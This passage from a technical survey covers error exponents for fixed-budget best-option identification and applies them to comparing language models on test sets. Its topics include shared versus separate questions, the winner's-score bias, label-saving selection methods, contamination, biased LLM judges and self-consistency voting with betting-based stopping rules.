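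*On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) proves that this is impossible even with two options whose draws either succeed or fail. Every procedure has some problem on which its exponent is at most about 82% of the ideal. The proof uses extreme cases, in which one option succeeds less than once in a billion draws, though Degenne thinks a sharper argument might work for less extreme ones. For options whose results are normally distributed with variance 1, the proof needs at least 380 billion options.

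Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, closed this gap. His theorem covers three or more options from any one-parameter exponential family, such as normal distributions with a common known variance. For every procedure that eventually finds the best option, there is a problem on which its exponent is at most the ideal one divided by

1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j−1))², with the sum over j from 3 to d

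This is 85% of the ideal exponent for three options and 55% for ten. The proof starts from one problem and builds several others, each with a different best option. To avoid errors on one of these, the procedure must draw enough samples from particular options whenever the data resemble the starting problem. Those options differ from problem to problem, and the budget is too small to meet every requirement.

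Equal sampling among d options is never worse than the ideal by more than a factor of d, as Degenne notes, because it gives each option 1/d of the samples and the ideal can give an option at most all of them. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, proved that with two success-or-failure options, no procedure matches equal sampling on every problem and beats it on at least one. For three or more normal options with equal variances, however, Goldberger cites a 2025 procedure by Imbens and colleagues that does both.

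Other researchers aim for the best worst-case guarantee relative to a measure of difficulty, usually the sum of 1/g_i² over the rivals. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, showed that not knowing a problem's difficulty reduces the best worst-case exponent by a factor of order ln d. Successive Rejects, which divides the budget into phases and drops an option after each, achieves this worst-case rate up to a constant. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023), in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, proved a better guarantee for Successive Rejects and a still better one for their own method, Continuous Rejects, which can drop an option in any round.

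Komiyama and colleagues' method, Almost Tracking, drops no options and does not require the budget in advance. It samples in batches and spreads each batch over all the options that have fewer draws than their target shares call for, so no single option can take up the whole batch. It achieves a constant fraction of the best worst-case rate. The proof requires target shares that never fall below a fixed positive minimum, but the ideal shares have no such minimum.

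### How tracking can destroy exponential decay

Li and Wan proved that pursuing the ideal shares can prevent the error probability from falling exponentially. Their first theorem concerns normal options with unknown means and variances. A procedure is consistent if its probability of choosing the best option tends to one on every such problem. If a consistent procedure's shares also converge to the ideal ones on every problem, its error probability still goes to zero, but its error exponent is zero on every problem. This holds even for two options, and for any rule for making the final choice.

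The proof compares the true problem P with another problem Q that has a different best option. Let w_i(Q) be the share of draws that option i gets in the long run when Q is true. Then

lim sup −(1/n) ln P(error when P is true) ≤ Σ w_i(Q) D(Q_i‖P_i)

This follows from the inequality of Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, applied to all the options at once. The relative entropy between the distributions of the full record under Q and P equals the sum over options i of D(Q_i‖P_i) times the expected number of draws from option i under Q. Reducing the record to whether the procedure chose Q's best option cannot increase this relative entropy. The procedure makes that choice with probability close to one under Q. The choice is an error under P, and if r is its probability under P, the reduced relative entropy is about ln(1/r) or more, up to a constant. So ln(1/r) cannot grow faster than the sum, and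 dividing by n gives the result.

Degenne and Goldberger use the same kind of argument. Li and Wan's new step is to find problems Q that make the right side as small as desired. In the example with A and B, leave A unchanged and replace B, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, by a normal option with mean 2 and a tiny standard deviation s. B is now the best option, and its ideal share is s/(1 + s). A single draw from the new B differs sharply from what the old B would produce, but D(Q_B‖P_B) grows only like ln(1/s) while the share shrinks like s:

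| s | Ideal share of B under Q | D(Q_B‖P_B) | Upper limit on the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0909 | 3.12 | 0.284 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 5.43 | 0.054 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 7.73 | 0.0077 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10.03 | 0.0010 |

The limit must hold for every s, so the exponent is zero, although the ideal exponent for this problem is 0.03125. With more options, the same change to one wrong option gives the same result.

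Such an error can arise by chance. Suppose a tracking procedure starts with two draws from each option, and B's two draws are almost equal and average more than 1, the true mean of A. B then appears to be the best option and to have almost no noise, so the procedure gives nearly all further draws to A. The estimate of A's mean settles near 1, so B still appears better. With a budget of n = 1,000 draws, the probability that B is never sampled again and is selected is roughly 2 in 10,000, and it falls only in proportion to 1/n. If the draws were split equally, the probability of error would be about 8 × 10⁻¹³.

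As Li and Wan report, Wu and Zhou proved in 2018 that OCBA and two of its variants lose exponential decay in this setting if the number of initial draws does not grow with the budget. The new theorem shows that any consistent procedure whose shares converge to the ideal ones has the same problem.

### Which problems are affected

Li and Wan also proved a converse, which depends on the infimum of Σ w_i(Q) D(Q_i‖P_i) over all problems Q with finite relative entropies and a different best option from P. If the infimum is zero, every consistent procedure with these long-run shares has exponent zero at P. If it is positive, at least one such procedure has an error probability that decays exponentially at P.

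The result depends on the distributions, the number of options and whether any wrong options are tied. The table shows when exponential decay is possible for a consistent procedure that tracks the ideal shares:

| Distributions | Two options | Three or more, all means different | Three or more, with tied wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known variances | yes | yes | no |
| Exponential | yes | no | no |
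| Poisson | no | no | no |
| Success or failure | no | no | no |
| Normal, unknown variances | no | no | no |

Ties can greatly reduce the exponent even when the variances are known. Suppose three normal options have variance 1 and means 1, 0 and 0, and that Q lowers the best option's mean to −1 and raises one of the others to 0.1. The two leading options under Q are so close that the ideal shares give them almost all the draws, leaving only about 0.2% for the option at −1. The resulting upper bound on the exponent is about 0.007, compared with an ideal exponent of 0.086, and it goes to zero as the 0.1 is reduced toward zero. In practice, this happens when the best option's early samples are low and the procedure then spends almost all its budget on separating two equally bad options.

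An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so an option whose mean v appears close to zero also appears to have very little noise. If two other options are competing for the lead, the low-mean option's ideal share of the sampling budget falls in proportion to v, while the relative entropy grows only like ln(1/v). With just two options, the share falls like 1/ln(1/v), which is slow enough to keep the exponent positive.

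With two success-or-failure options, an option's ideal share of the budget goes to zero as its failure rate approaches zero, but extremely slowly. If one option succeeds half the time and the other fails once in a million draws, the second option's ideal share is still 21%. The theorem does not give the budget size at which this starts to matter.

Li and Wan simulated three procedures: BOLD; a version of OCBA that aims for the exact ideal shares; and a modified expected-improvement rule, which judges options by how much another draw is likely to help. Budgets ranged from 50 to 2,400 draws, starting with two draws from each option. Each estimate came from 200,000 runs, with importance sampling where errors were very rare. All options with normally distributed draws had variance 0.5.

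With known variances and two options, the estimated exponents matched the ideal. With three different means they stayed positive but below the ideal, and with tied wrong options they fell towards zero. When the procedures had to estimate the variances, the exponents fell close to zero in all three cases. BOLD and OCBA also followed the predicted pattern for exponential distributions. Their exponents stayed near the ideal of 0.06 with two options and fell towards zero with three.

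### Reserving draws for equal sampling

The remedy is to divide part of the budget equally among the options, regardless of the data. Wu and Zhou proved that an initial sample proportional to the budget restores exponential decay of the probability of a wrong choice under OCBA. Li and Wan later showed that the combination can beat equal sampling.

Let λ be the fraction of the budget left for tracking after an equal first stage. For d options from a common one-parameter exponential family, and for small enough λ, the exponent is exactly

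[ 1 + (d/2 − 1) λ ] × the exponent of equal sampling

When an error occurs, the best option and its nearest competitor are most likely almost tied in the sample. The estimated ideal shares then give each of them about half of the draws that are not split equally. Each one's total share rises from 1/d to (1 − λ)/d + λ/2, an increase by a factor of 1 + λ(d/2 − 1). For three options with means 1, 0 and 0 and variance 1, the error exponent is zero under pure tracking, 1/12 under equal sampling and (1 + λ/2)/12 under the combination. With two options there is no gain, because equal sampling already gives each half.

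The combination also works for normal options with unknown variances, where pure tracking always fails. For small λ, it beats equal sampling if there are at least three options, or two with different variances. With means 5, 0 and −2 and variances 4, 1 and 1, the exponent rises from 5/6 to about 5/6 + 7λ/6.

How small λ must be depends on the unknown distributions, so the theorems do not specify what fraction to reserve. Li and Wan simulated the example with means 1, 0 and −0.5 and unknown variances, reserving half the budget for equal sampling. At 2,400 draws, all three combined procedures had estimated exponents of about 0.21, compared with 0.17 for equal sampling alone and 0.22 for the ideal shares.

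## Comparing AI models on a test set

A common way to choose between AI models is to give them a set of questions and pick the one with the most correct answers. If the questions are drawn independently from a large population, this is another selection rule applied to a finite sample, and a model's true accuracy is its probability of correctly answering a random question from that population.

### The exponent for shared questions

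Let A be the more accurate of two models. For a random question, let b be the probability that only A is right and c the probability that only B is right. Questions that both get right or both get wrong add equally to the two scores. A's lead is therefore the number of questions that only A got right minus the number that only B got right. This is a vote between two answers with probabilities b and c, so the plurality formula gives the error exponent:

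I = −ln( 1 − (√b − √c)² )

Now suppose that the models answer separate sets of n questions each. We can match A's first question with B's first question, and so on, without changing either score. The results in each match are independent, so the probability that only A is right is p_A(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the two accuracies, and the probability that only B is right is (1 − p_A)p_B. With these values of b and c, the formula becomes

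I = −2 ln( √(p_A p_B) + √((1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)) )

because 1 − (√b − √c)² equals 1 − b − c + 2√(bc), which is then the square of the expression in the large brackets.

Suppose one model has an accuracy of 80% and another has 75%. If only the first is right on a fraction b = 0.08 of the questions, and only the second on c = 0.03, then both are right on 72% of questions and both are wrong on 17%.

| | Shared questions | Separate questions |
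|---|---|---|
| Error exponent | 0.0121 | 0.0036 |
| e^(−nI) reaches 1% | 381 questions | 1,281 per model |
| Actual error probability reaches 1% | about 245 questions | about 770 per model |

The last row counts ties as errors. Separate sets require 2,562 questions in total under the exponential bound, almost seven times as many as a shared set. The gap is 5 percentage points either way, but the variance of A's lead per question is 0.11 with shared questions and 0.35 with separate ones. When B catches up on a shared set, both models typically score about 78%.

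The accuracies alone do not determine the exponent for shared questions. The next table keeps them at 80% and 75% and changes how often the models differ:

| Only A right | Only B right | Exponent | Questions for e^(−nI) = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.0513 | 90 |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.0121 | 381 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0051 | 910 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0036 | 1,281 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0028 | 1,651 |

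In the fourth row the models' results are independent, and sharing questions makes no difference to the exponent. In the last row they are never both wrong, so a hard question for one is an easy one for the other, and sharing is slightly worse than using separate sets. Language models usually find the same questions hard, which puts most real comparisons in the upper part of the table. (If questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the number of groups may matter more than the number of questions.)

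With more than two models, the second most accurate model is again not always the one most likely to beat the best model by luck. Suppose a third model, C, has an accuracy of 74%, and that A is right and C wrong on 20% of questions, while C is right and A wrong on 14%. C's exponent is 0.0054, less than half of B's. C is less accurate than B but more likely to beat A by luck, because C's results resemble A's less than B's do.

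### The winner's score

Choosing the wrong model is a different error from overestimating the chosen model's accuracy. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make their mistakes independently. No choice among them is wrong, but on a 500-question test, the highest score will be about 3.3 percentage points too high on average. When the models are equally good, this bias shrinks only like 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. If one model is clearly the best, it gets the highest score nearly every time and the bias becomes exponentially small in n, although its score still has a standard error of order 1/√n.

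Li and Long measured the effect on set-ups for running a language model, which they call recipes. A recipe fixes the prompt, how many answers to sample, how to combine them and when to stop. They used recorded answers and split the questions at random 3,000 times for each collection of recipes. In each split, they picked the recipe with the fewest errors on 150 questions and calculated a 95% upper bound on its error rate as if they had chosen it in advance. They then compared the bound with the recipe's error rate on the remaining questions.

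With 25 recipes for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, the bound was too low in 22.5% of splits. It was too low in 21.6% of splits with 27 recipes for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, and in 8–9% with collections of four or five recipes. For recipes fixed before the split, the average failure rate was 4.2–6.8%, close to the intended 5%. Selection made the selected recipe's error rate look 0.5 to 2 percentage points too low on average, enough to invalidate a bound with little margin.

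One remedy is to test the winner on new questions. Another is a bound that holds for every candidate at once. Let L be a recipe's true error rate and L̂ its error rate on n questions. When all M recipes get equal weight in advance, Li and Long's bound is

D(L̂‖L) ≤ [ ln M + ln(1/δ) + ln( 2√n · n(n+1) ) ] / n

where D is the relative entropy between coins with these probabilities and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The term ln M is the selection penalty, and the last term mostly pays for the freedom to stop at any sample size. In one test with four recipes, 659 questions and δ = 0.05, the three terms were 1.4, 3.0 and 16.9. The selected recipe had an error rate of 3.9%, and the bound was 10.9%. Fixing the sample size in advance would have lowered the bound to 6.6%.

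Comparing more candidates therefore increases the number of questions required much less than optional stopping does. To bound a true error rate of 2% within a factor of two, the formula requires 4,076 questions for four recipes and 4,388 for 24. The formula is also conservative, since its bound held in all 12,000 splits although it was allowed to fail in 5% of them.

Showing that one method is better than another can take far less data than bounding either method's error rate. With Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Long compared a vote over nine answers with a single answer. A paired analysis needed 935 GSM8K questions to establish that the vote was better, while waiting for separate bounds on the two error rates to stop overlapping would have taken about 21,273. Pairing explains only part of this reduction. Separate bounds can overlap long after a difference is clear, and the two methods shared one sampled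 answer, which made their results more alike than those of two different models.

### Saving labels

Sometimes most of the work in a test is finding out which answers are correct, for example when an expert has to write reference answers. If two models give the same answer to a question, labeling that question cannot change which model is ahead. In the example with A and B, both are right on 72% of questions. If each question has only one correct answer, A and B give the same answer on all of these, so the evaluator can skip them. A test with 381 shared questions then needs about 107 labels on average, or about 42 if A and B also give the same answer whenever both are wrong.

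*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to many models and to free-text answers. Its method, Select-LLM, starts by giving every model the same probability of being the best. It then selects the question on which the models' answers have the lowest average similarity, with more weight on pairs of models that both have a high probability of being the best. Once that question is labeled, the method updates the probabilities and repeats. Because of the weighting, it uses few labels to separate weak models from each other.

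That approach requires all the questions in advance. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where questions arrive one at a time and the evaluator must decide immediately whether to request a label. The method requests a label with a probability that rises with the disagreement among the models and with the remaining uncertainty about which is best. It then divides each observed loss by that probability, because otherwise questions on which the models disagree would count too much in their scores.

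### Saving model calls

When labels already exist, running the models is the main cost. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) puts the cost of evaluating 153 models on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, at almost 800 dollars. It applies a method called UCB-E, which always tests the model with the highest value of

average score + √(a / number of questions answered)

A model that has answered few questions gets a larger allowance, so a poor start does not rule it out. The probability of missing the best model decays exponentially with the number of evaluations. But this guarantee requires a suitable value of *a*, which depends on gaps between the models that the evaluator does not know.

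UCB-E does not use the similarity between models. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* adds paired comparisons to Successive Rejects, the method that drops one option after each phase. As the exponent for shared questions shows, this should help because paired comparison removes the noise from questions that are hard or easy for every model.

Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, instead use similarity to predict how a model would do on questions it has not yet answered, based on patterns in which models get which questions right. They then use each new result to correct the predictions for bias. If predicted and actual results have correlation ρ, the best weight on the predictions reduces the variance to at most 1 − ρ² times its original value. Since the exponent for small gaps is inversely proportional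 to the variance, a correlation of 0.7 should roughly halve the number of calls. In their experiments, treating the predictions as real results did worse than using no predictions.

Models also differ in price. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) computes an index for each configuration, which is a combination of model, prompt and settings. The index is how high a guaranteed score from an alternative would have to be before further testing of that configuration stopped being worth its cost. The method tests the configuration with the highest index and signals a stop when that configuration has already answered every question.

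*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also takes prices into account but uses preferences between pairs of answers instead of scores. It assumes that one model beats every other in more than half of their direct comparisons. Its method tracks estimated best shares and reaches the lowest possible cost in the limit as the allowed error probability goes to zero. Tracking works well in this setting, where the stopping time depends on the data.

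Four of these studies report savings on existing benchmarks:

| Study | Cost reduced | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durmazkeser and colleagues | labels | 23 datasets, 156 models | 15–82% fewer than the best alternative |
| Turrin and colleagues | labels | 10 datasets, over 130 models | up to 72% fewer than alternatives |
| Tolochinsky and colleagues | model calls | 2 collections of benchmarks, 1,000 models at a time | up to 46% fewer than UCB-E for 95% success |
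| Xie and colleagues | price of model calls | 4 benchmarks, 103 to 1,500 configurations at a time | often almost no loss in score at 1–2% of the full cost |

The percentages cannot be compared because each study measures its saving against a different baseline. Xie and colleagues give almost full credit for choosing a configuration nearly as good as the best, which is easier than finding the best one. They also used the same benchmarks to help choose their trade-off between cost and quality, and one version of their method used average scores from those benchmarks. Their optimality result assumes a normal model of the scores, and they state that it does not guarantee finding the best configuration for arbitrary distributions.

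All four studies define the best model as the one with the highest score on the full set of questions, so testing every question can never give a wrong answer by their definition. The full set is itself a sample, and the worse model can score highest on it by chance. If 4% of questions are answered correctly only by the better of two models and 3% only by the worse one, the worse one ties or leads in about 13% of samples of 1,000 questions. A method that finds the top scorer with a tenth of the effort will usually pick the wrong model in those samples too.

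### Unrepresentative questions and leaked answers

In every formula above, the true distribution is the one that produced the test questions. A larger test makes it more likely that we choose the model with the higher expected accuracy on that distribution, but this model may be worse for what people will use it for. Suppose A answers 90% of maths questions and 60% of legal questions correctly, while B answers 80% and 75%. If the test is 80% maths and 20% legal questions, A's expected accuracy is 84% and B's is 79%, so A almost always scores higher on a long test. But a user who asks equal numbers of both kinds would get 75% correct answers from A and 77.5% from B on average.

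Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, randomly divided 12 public benchmarks into two groups of six, 500 times. In 92% of the divisions, the two groups had different top models. Wang argues that adding questions to the same benchmarks would not resolve this, because the stronger models' scores vary along only about three to five independent directions and leave other abilities unmeasured. But some of these disagreements must come from near-ties, since the leading models had very similar average scores and a small change in the mix of tests could alter first place. The result shows that first place on such a list is weak evidence of performance on other tests, but it does not show that large differences between models would reverse as easily.

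Contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training, shifts the model's expected score. Suppose B, the 75% model in the main example, has memorised the answers to a random 10% of the questions. Its expected score rises to 77.5%. The probability that only A is right falls from 0.08 to 0.072, and the probability that only B is right rises from 0.03 to 0.047. The exponent drops to 0.0027, and the bound now requires 1,732 shared questions instead of 381. If B has memorised more than 20% of the questions, its expected score is higher than A's, and lengthening the test with the same share of leaked questions makes B more likely to score higher.

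### Biased judges

For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe such a judge by two rates. If it marks a fraction t of wrong answers and a fraction f of right answers as wrong, a model with true error rate R receives a judged error rate of

f + (t − f) R

When t and f are the same for both models, and t is larger than f, the judge keeps the models in the same order but shrinks the gap between their scores. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a gap of 5 percentage points becomes 4.25.

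The ranking can change when the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose the judge catches 90% of A's wrong answers but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more convincing, and marks 5% of each model's right answers as wrong. A's true error rate of 20% then becomes a judged rate of 22%, while B's 25% becomes 21.25%. The probability of choosing A, the more accurate model, therefore decays exponentially as the test set grows.

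In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that no number of judge scores is enough to reliably identify the best system if the judge's bias may differ between systems in unknown ways. For any procedure that uses only these scores, there are two situations in which the scores have the same distribution but different systems are best. The procedure behaves identically in both, so in at least one it is wrong with probability at least one half.

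People therefore have to check some of the answers, and how they choose which ones matters. If they check mainly those that the judge rated poorly, the average of their scores describes poorly rated answers rather than all answers. Ao and colleagues correct for this by checking each answer with a known positive probability π. To the judge's average score they add the average of

(human score − judge score) / π

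where unchecked answers count as zero. The result is an unbiased estimate of the average human score for a fixed number of answers. Human work goes further when one label can score several systems. If an expert records what a customer's request was about, that record shows which of the competing systems classified it correctly. Ao and colleagues prove that sharing labels in this way can lower the cost of finding the best system, even when the systems' results are independent.

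Feng and colleagues estimate the rates t and f from human labels, then test whether a model's true error rate is below a safety limit. More judge labels make the judged error rate more precise but do not improve the estimates of t and f, so the number of human labels limits the precision of the whole test. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method they tried was clearly less powerful than a test that used the exact values of t and f.

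Rankings based on human preferences can also be very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 snapshot of the maths leaderboard on Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The data were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29 for the model in first place. The paper's method combines such votes with a judge's predictions, corrects for the judge's bias, and gives the predictions less weight when they are poor. In synthetic experiments, this cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53%. The paper also proves that, unless the judge is perfect, standard estimates of the models' win rates against each other remain reliable only if the platform keeps choosing some comparisons at random.

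## Voting over repeated answers from an AI model

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can reason differently and reach different answers to the same question. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, samples several attempts and returns the most common final answer. This is a plurality vote over draws from the model's distribution of answers. The vote's error exponent therefore describes how fast it settles on the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong.

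As in any plurality vote, the result depends on whether the wrong attempts agree. *Which Answers Agree?* gives the example of 20 recorded attempts, eight of them right. A vote among nine of the 20, drawn at random, picks the right answer 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong attempts all give different answers, but 20.5% of the time if they all give the same one.

### Are the attempts independent?

With standard sampling, each attempt starts afresh from the same prompt, so the attempts should be independent. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a model's agreement on wrong answers this assumption can explain. The researchers took batches of attempts in which a wrong answer won the vote and measured the average share of votes it received. They then simulated independent draws, using answer probabilities estimated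 from other batches on the same question.

For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options each) and the AIME mathematics competition. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59–78% on AIME. Letting the answer probabilities vary between batches more than accounts for the rest. However, the GPT-4.1 data came from a different pipeline, so the gap may reflect how that pipeline collected the attempts. If the probabilities do vary between batches, a longer vote within one batch finds the most probable answer for that batch, which may differ from the model's most probable answer overall.

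### Bounds and simulated errors

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan compared their bounds with simulated votes among three answers, with invented probabilities of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27. The normal approximation, corrected for small samples, closely matched the simulated error, while the exponential bounds were much too high. After 1,000 attempts, for example, the vote misses the most probable answer with probability about 0.14, but Hoeffding's bound is 0.64 and the Bernstein and Chernoff bounds are both about 0.54. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 4,400 attempts, far more than most users would pay for on one question.

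One measure of how clearly a model favours its leading answer is g²/σ², the signal-to-noise ratio of the vote difference between the top two answers. For small gaps g, this is about twice the error exponent. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, harder problems had lower and more variable ratios. This suggests that the ratio can indicate difficulty without an answer key. But the two models tested had just had extra training on the MATH-500 questions themselves, with a reward for raising this ratio, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models.

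Such test-time training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In its simplest form, it rewards attempts that agree with the majority. The ideal result is an exponential tilting, which multiplies the majority answer's probability by a constant and rescales the distribution. In the running example, doubling A's weight changes the probabilities to 0.667 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.133 for C. The error exponent rises from 0.026 to 0.147, so the vote needs less than a fifth as many attempts for the same error probability.

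After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with the reward for a high signal-to-noise ratio, the accuracy of its 100-attempt vote rose from 62.2% to 85.6%. Tilting towards the majority answer on each question cannot explain this rise, because it does not change which answer is most common, so the training must also have changed the most common answer on some questions.

### Deciding when to stop

The gap is unknown in practice, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan propose a stopping rule based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money. Before each attempt, the gambler bets at even odds that it will give the current leader rather than the runner-up, and the bet is void if it gives neither. If the leader is no more probable than the runner-up, these bets are never favourable, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. A second gambler bets on the leader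 against all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when both gamblers have reached 1/ε.

This takes roughly

2(p₁ + p₂) ln(1/ε) / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the leader and the runner-up. For the running example and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 184, close to the 179 from the exponent.

On MATH-500, with ε = 0.1 and a limit of 100 attempts per question, the rule used 74.9 attempts on average for the 7B model and 86.5 for a 1.5B model, both before the extra training. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote's. The saving is modest because, on many questions, no answer has a clear enough lead by the time the limit is reached.

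The proof of the guarantee has a gap. It assumes that, throughout sampling, the leading answer never has a higher true probability than the runner-up. The proof therefore does not cover errors that occur after the most probable answer has led for a while and then fallen behind.

The rule can also fail to stop even when one answer leads clearly. Suppose one answer has probability 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each. One of the seven is the runner-up, and the other six have a combined probability of 0.6, so the second gambler tends to lose money. A version that tests more runners-up separately reduces this problem.

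### Certifying the most probable answer

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, avoid pooling the other answers. Their method tests whether one particular answer is the model's unique most probable answer. The user has to name this target without looking at the attempts used in the test, for example by taking the winner of a separate first batch. CITE certifies the target when it meets two conditions:

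- A gambler betting on the target against the current runner-up has reached 3/ε.
- A lower bound on the target's probability exceeds an upper bound on the probability of every answer that has not yet appeared.

The second condition is necessary because the model might have a more probable answer that has not come up by chance. After t attempts, the upper bound is the smallest u for which

(1 − u)^t / u ≤ ε/3

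With ε = 0.05 and 100 attempts, u is about 0.066. The betting test and the two bounds each fail with probability at most ε/3, so the probability that CITE certifies a target that is not the unique most probable answer is at most ε, however long sampling continues.

The expected number of attempts grows like 1/g² for a small gap g, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on how many answers are possible. Ota and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee needs far fewer attempts on average, unless the target's probability is very small.

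One of the paper's motivating examples is a model that rates how urgently emergency patients need a doctor. A certificate would show that a particular rating is the model's most probable one for a patient. Checking whether the rating is medically correct would require evidence from outside the model.

### When a wrong answer leads

Li and Long state that the probability of a wrong vote falls exponentially with the number of attempts if the right answer is the model's most likely one, but that the probability of a right vote falls exponentially if a wrong answer is the most likely. The same formula gives the rate in the second case, with the two answers exchanged. In the running example, if B were the right answer, a single attempt would be right 30% of the time, but a vote over 100 attempts would be right only about 1% of the time.

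In one experiment, gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each attempted every MATH-500 problem nine times. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of all problems. In most of the other failures, the right answer never appeared, so no way of choosing among the nine answers could have found it.

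These percentages are only rough estimates of how often a wrong answer is the most probable one, since the most probable answer can lose a nine-vote count when its lead is small. Each attempt also had a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so some failures may come from unfinished reasoning.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy. The study drew 64 attempts at each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models without special training for long reasoning. Compared with a single attempt, a 64-attempt vote lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

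The two findings are compatible because the count does not reflect the size of each loss. A question that the model gets right in 2% of single attempts and never by voting counts as harmed, although it loses only 2 percentage points. Some other questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. Voting reduced accuracy on most questions because these models' most frequent answer is usually wrong on this test.

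Stronger models have far fewer such questions. *PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to divide attempts among questions, reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached about 82% on GPQA Diamond by voting. A long vote could therefore do lasting harm on at most about 18% of the questions.

High agreement did not reliably identify right answers in Bahuguna's study. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. He also measured Qwen's confidence in its chosen option letter, relative to the alternatives, when it answered. Across different questions, high confidence was more common in right attempts than in wrong ones. Among attempts at the same question, which are what a vote would have to compare, he found no clear difference.

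### Accuracy averaged over questions

Voting can converge exponentially on every question and still converge slowly on average, because some questions have very small gaps. Let a question's margin Δ be the right answer's probability minus that of the strongest wrong answer. For small positive Δ, a vote over n attempts is wrong with probability about Φ(−Δ√n/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the margins have density f just above zero, these questions add

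∫ f Φ(−Δ√n/σ) dΔ = (fσ/√n) ∫ Φ(−x) dx = fσ/√(2πn)

to the average error, with both integrals starting at zero and x = Δ√n/σ. After n attempts, the vote is still unreliable on questions with margins below about 1/√n, and the share of such questions also shrinks like 1/√n.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the right answer's probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The table compares the average error with the error on a single question whose right answer has probability 0.6:

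| Attempts | Average over questions | Single question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.113 | 0.247 |
| 101 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| 1,001 | 0.0126 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

If a wrong answer leads on some questions, the average error approaches a floor equal to the share of such questions. Where the wrong answer's lead is narrow, the vote sometimes picks the right answer by chance, which offsets some of the errors on questions where the right answer narrowly leads. If the density of margins just below zero is smaller than the density just above it, the error above the floor still shrinks like 1/√n. If the two densities are equal, the 1/√n terms cancel, and the remainder typically shrinks like 1/n. For example, if the right answer's probability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, average accuracy is exactly one half for every odd number of attempts. The probability that the vote misses the model's leading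 answer still shrinks like 1/√n, because misses count whether the vote lands on a right answer or a wrong one.

Because a fixed test has finitely many questions, it has a smallest non-zero margin, and convergence eventually becomes exponential. Reaching that point may take an impractical number of attempts, since a margin of 0.01 requires well over 10,000.

Li and Long report errors separately for two halves of each test. Combining the halves gives these error rates, in percent:

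| Attempts | gpt-4.1-mini, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | gpt-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 31.8 | 35.6 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 28.8 | 31.4 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 29.2 | 28.4 |
| 17 | – | 6.7 | – | – |

The curves for gpt-4.1-mini are nearly flat after five attempts. For Qwen on GSM8K, the curve 5.7 + 4.2/√n passes within 0.2 percentage points of all five values. But this curve has two fitted constants, and votes of at most 17 attempts include too few to test a rate that holds for large n.

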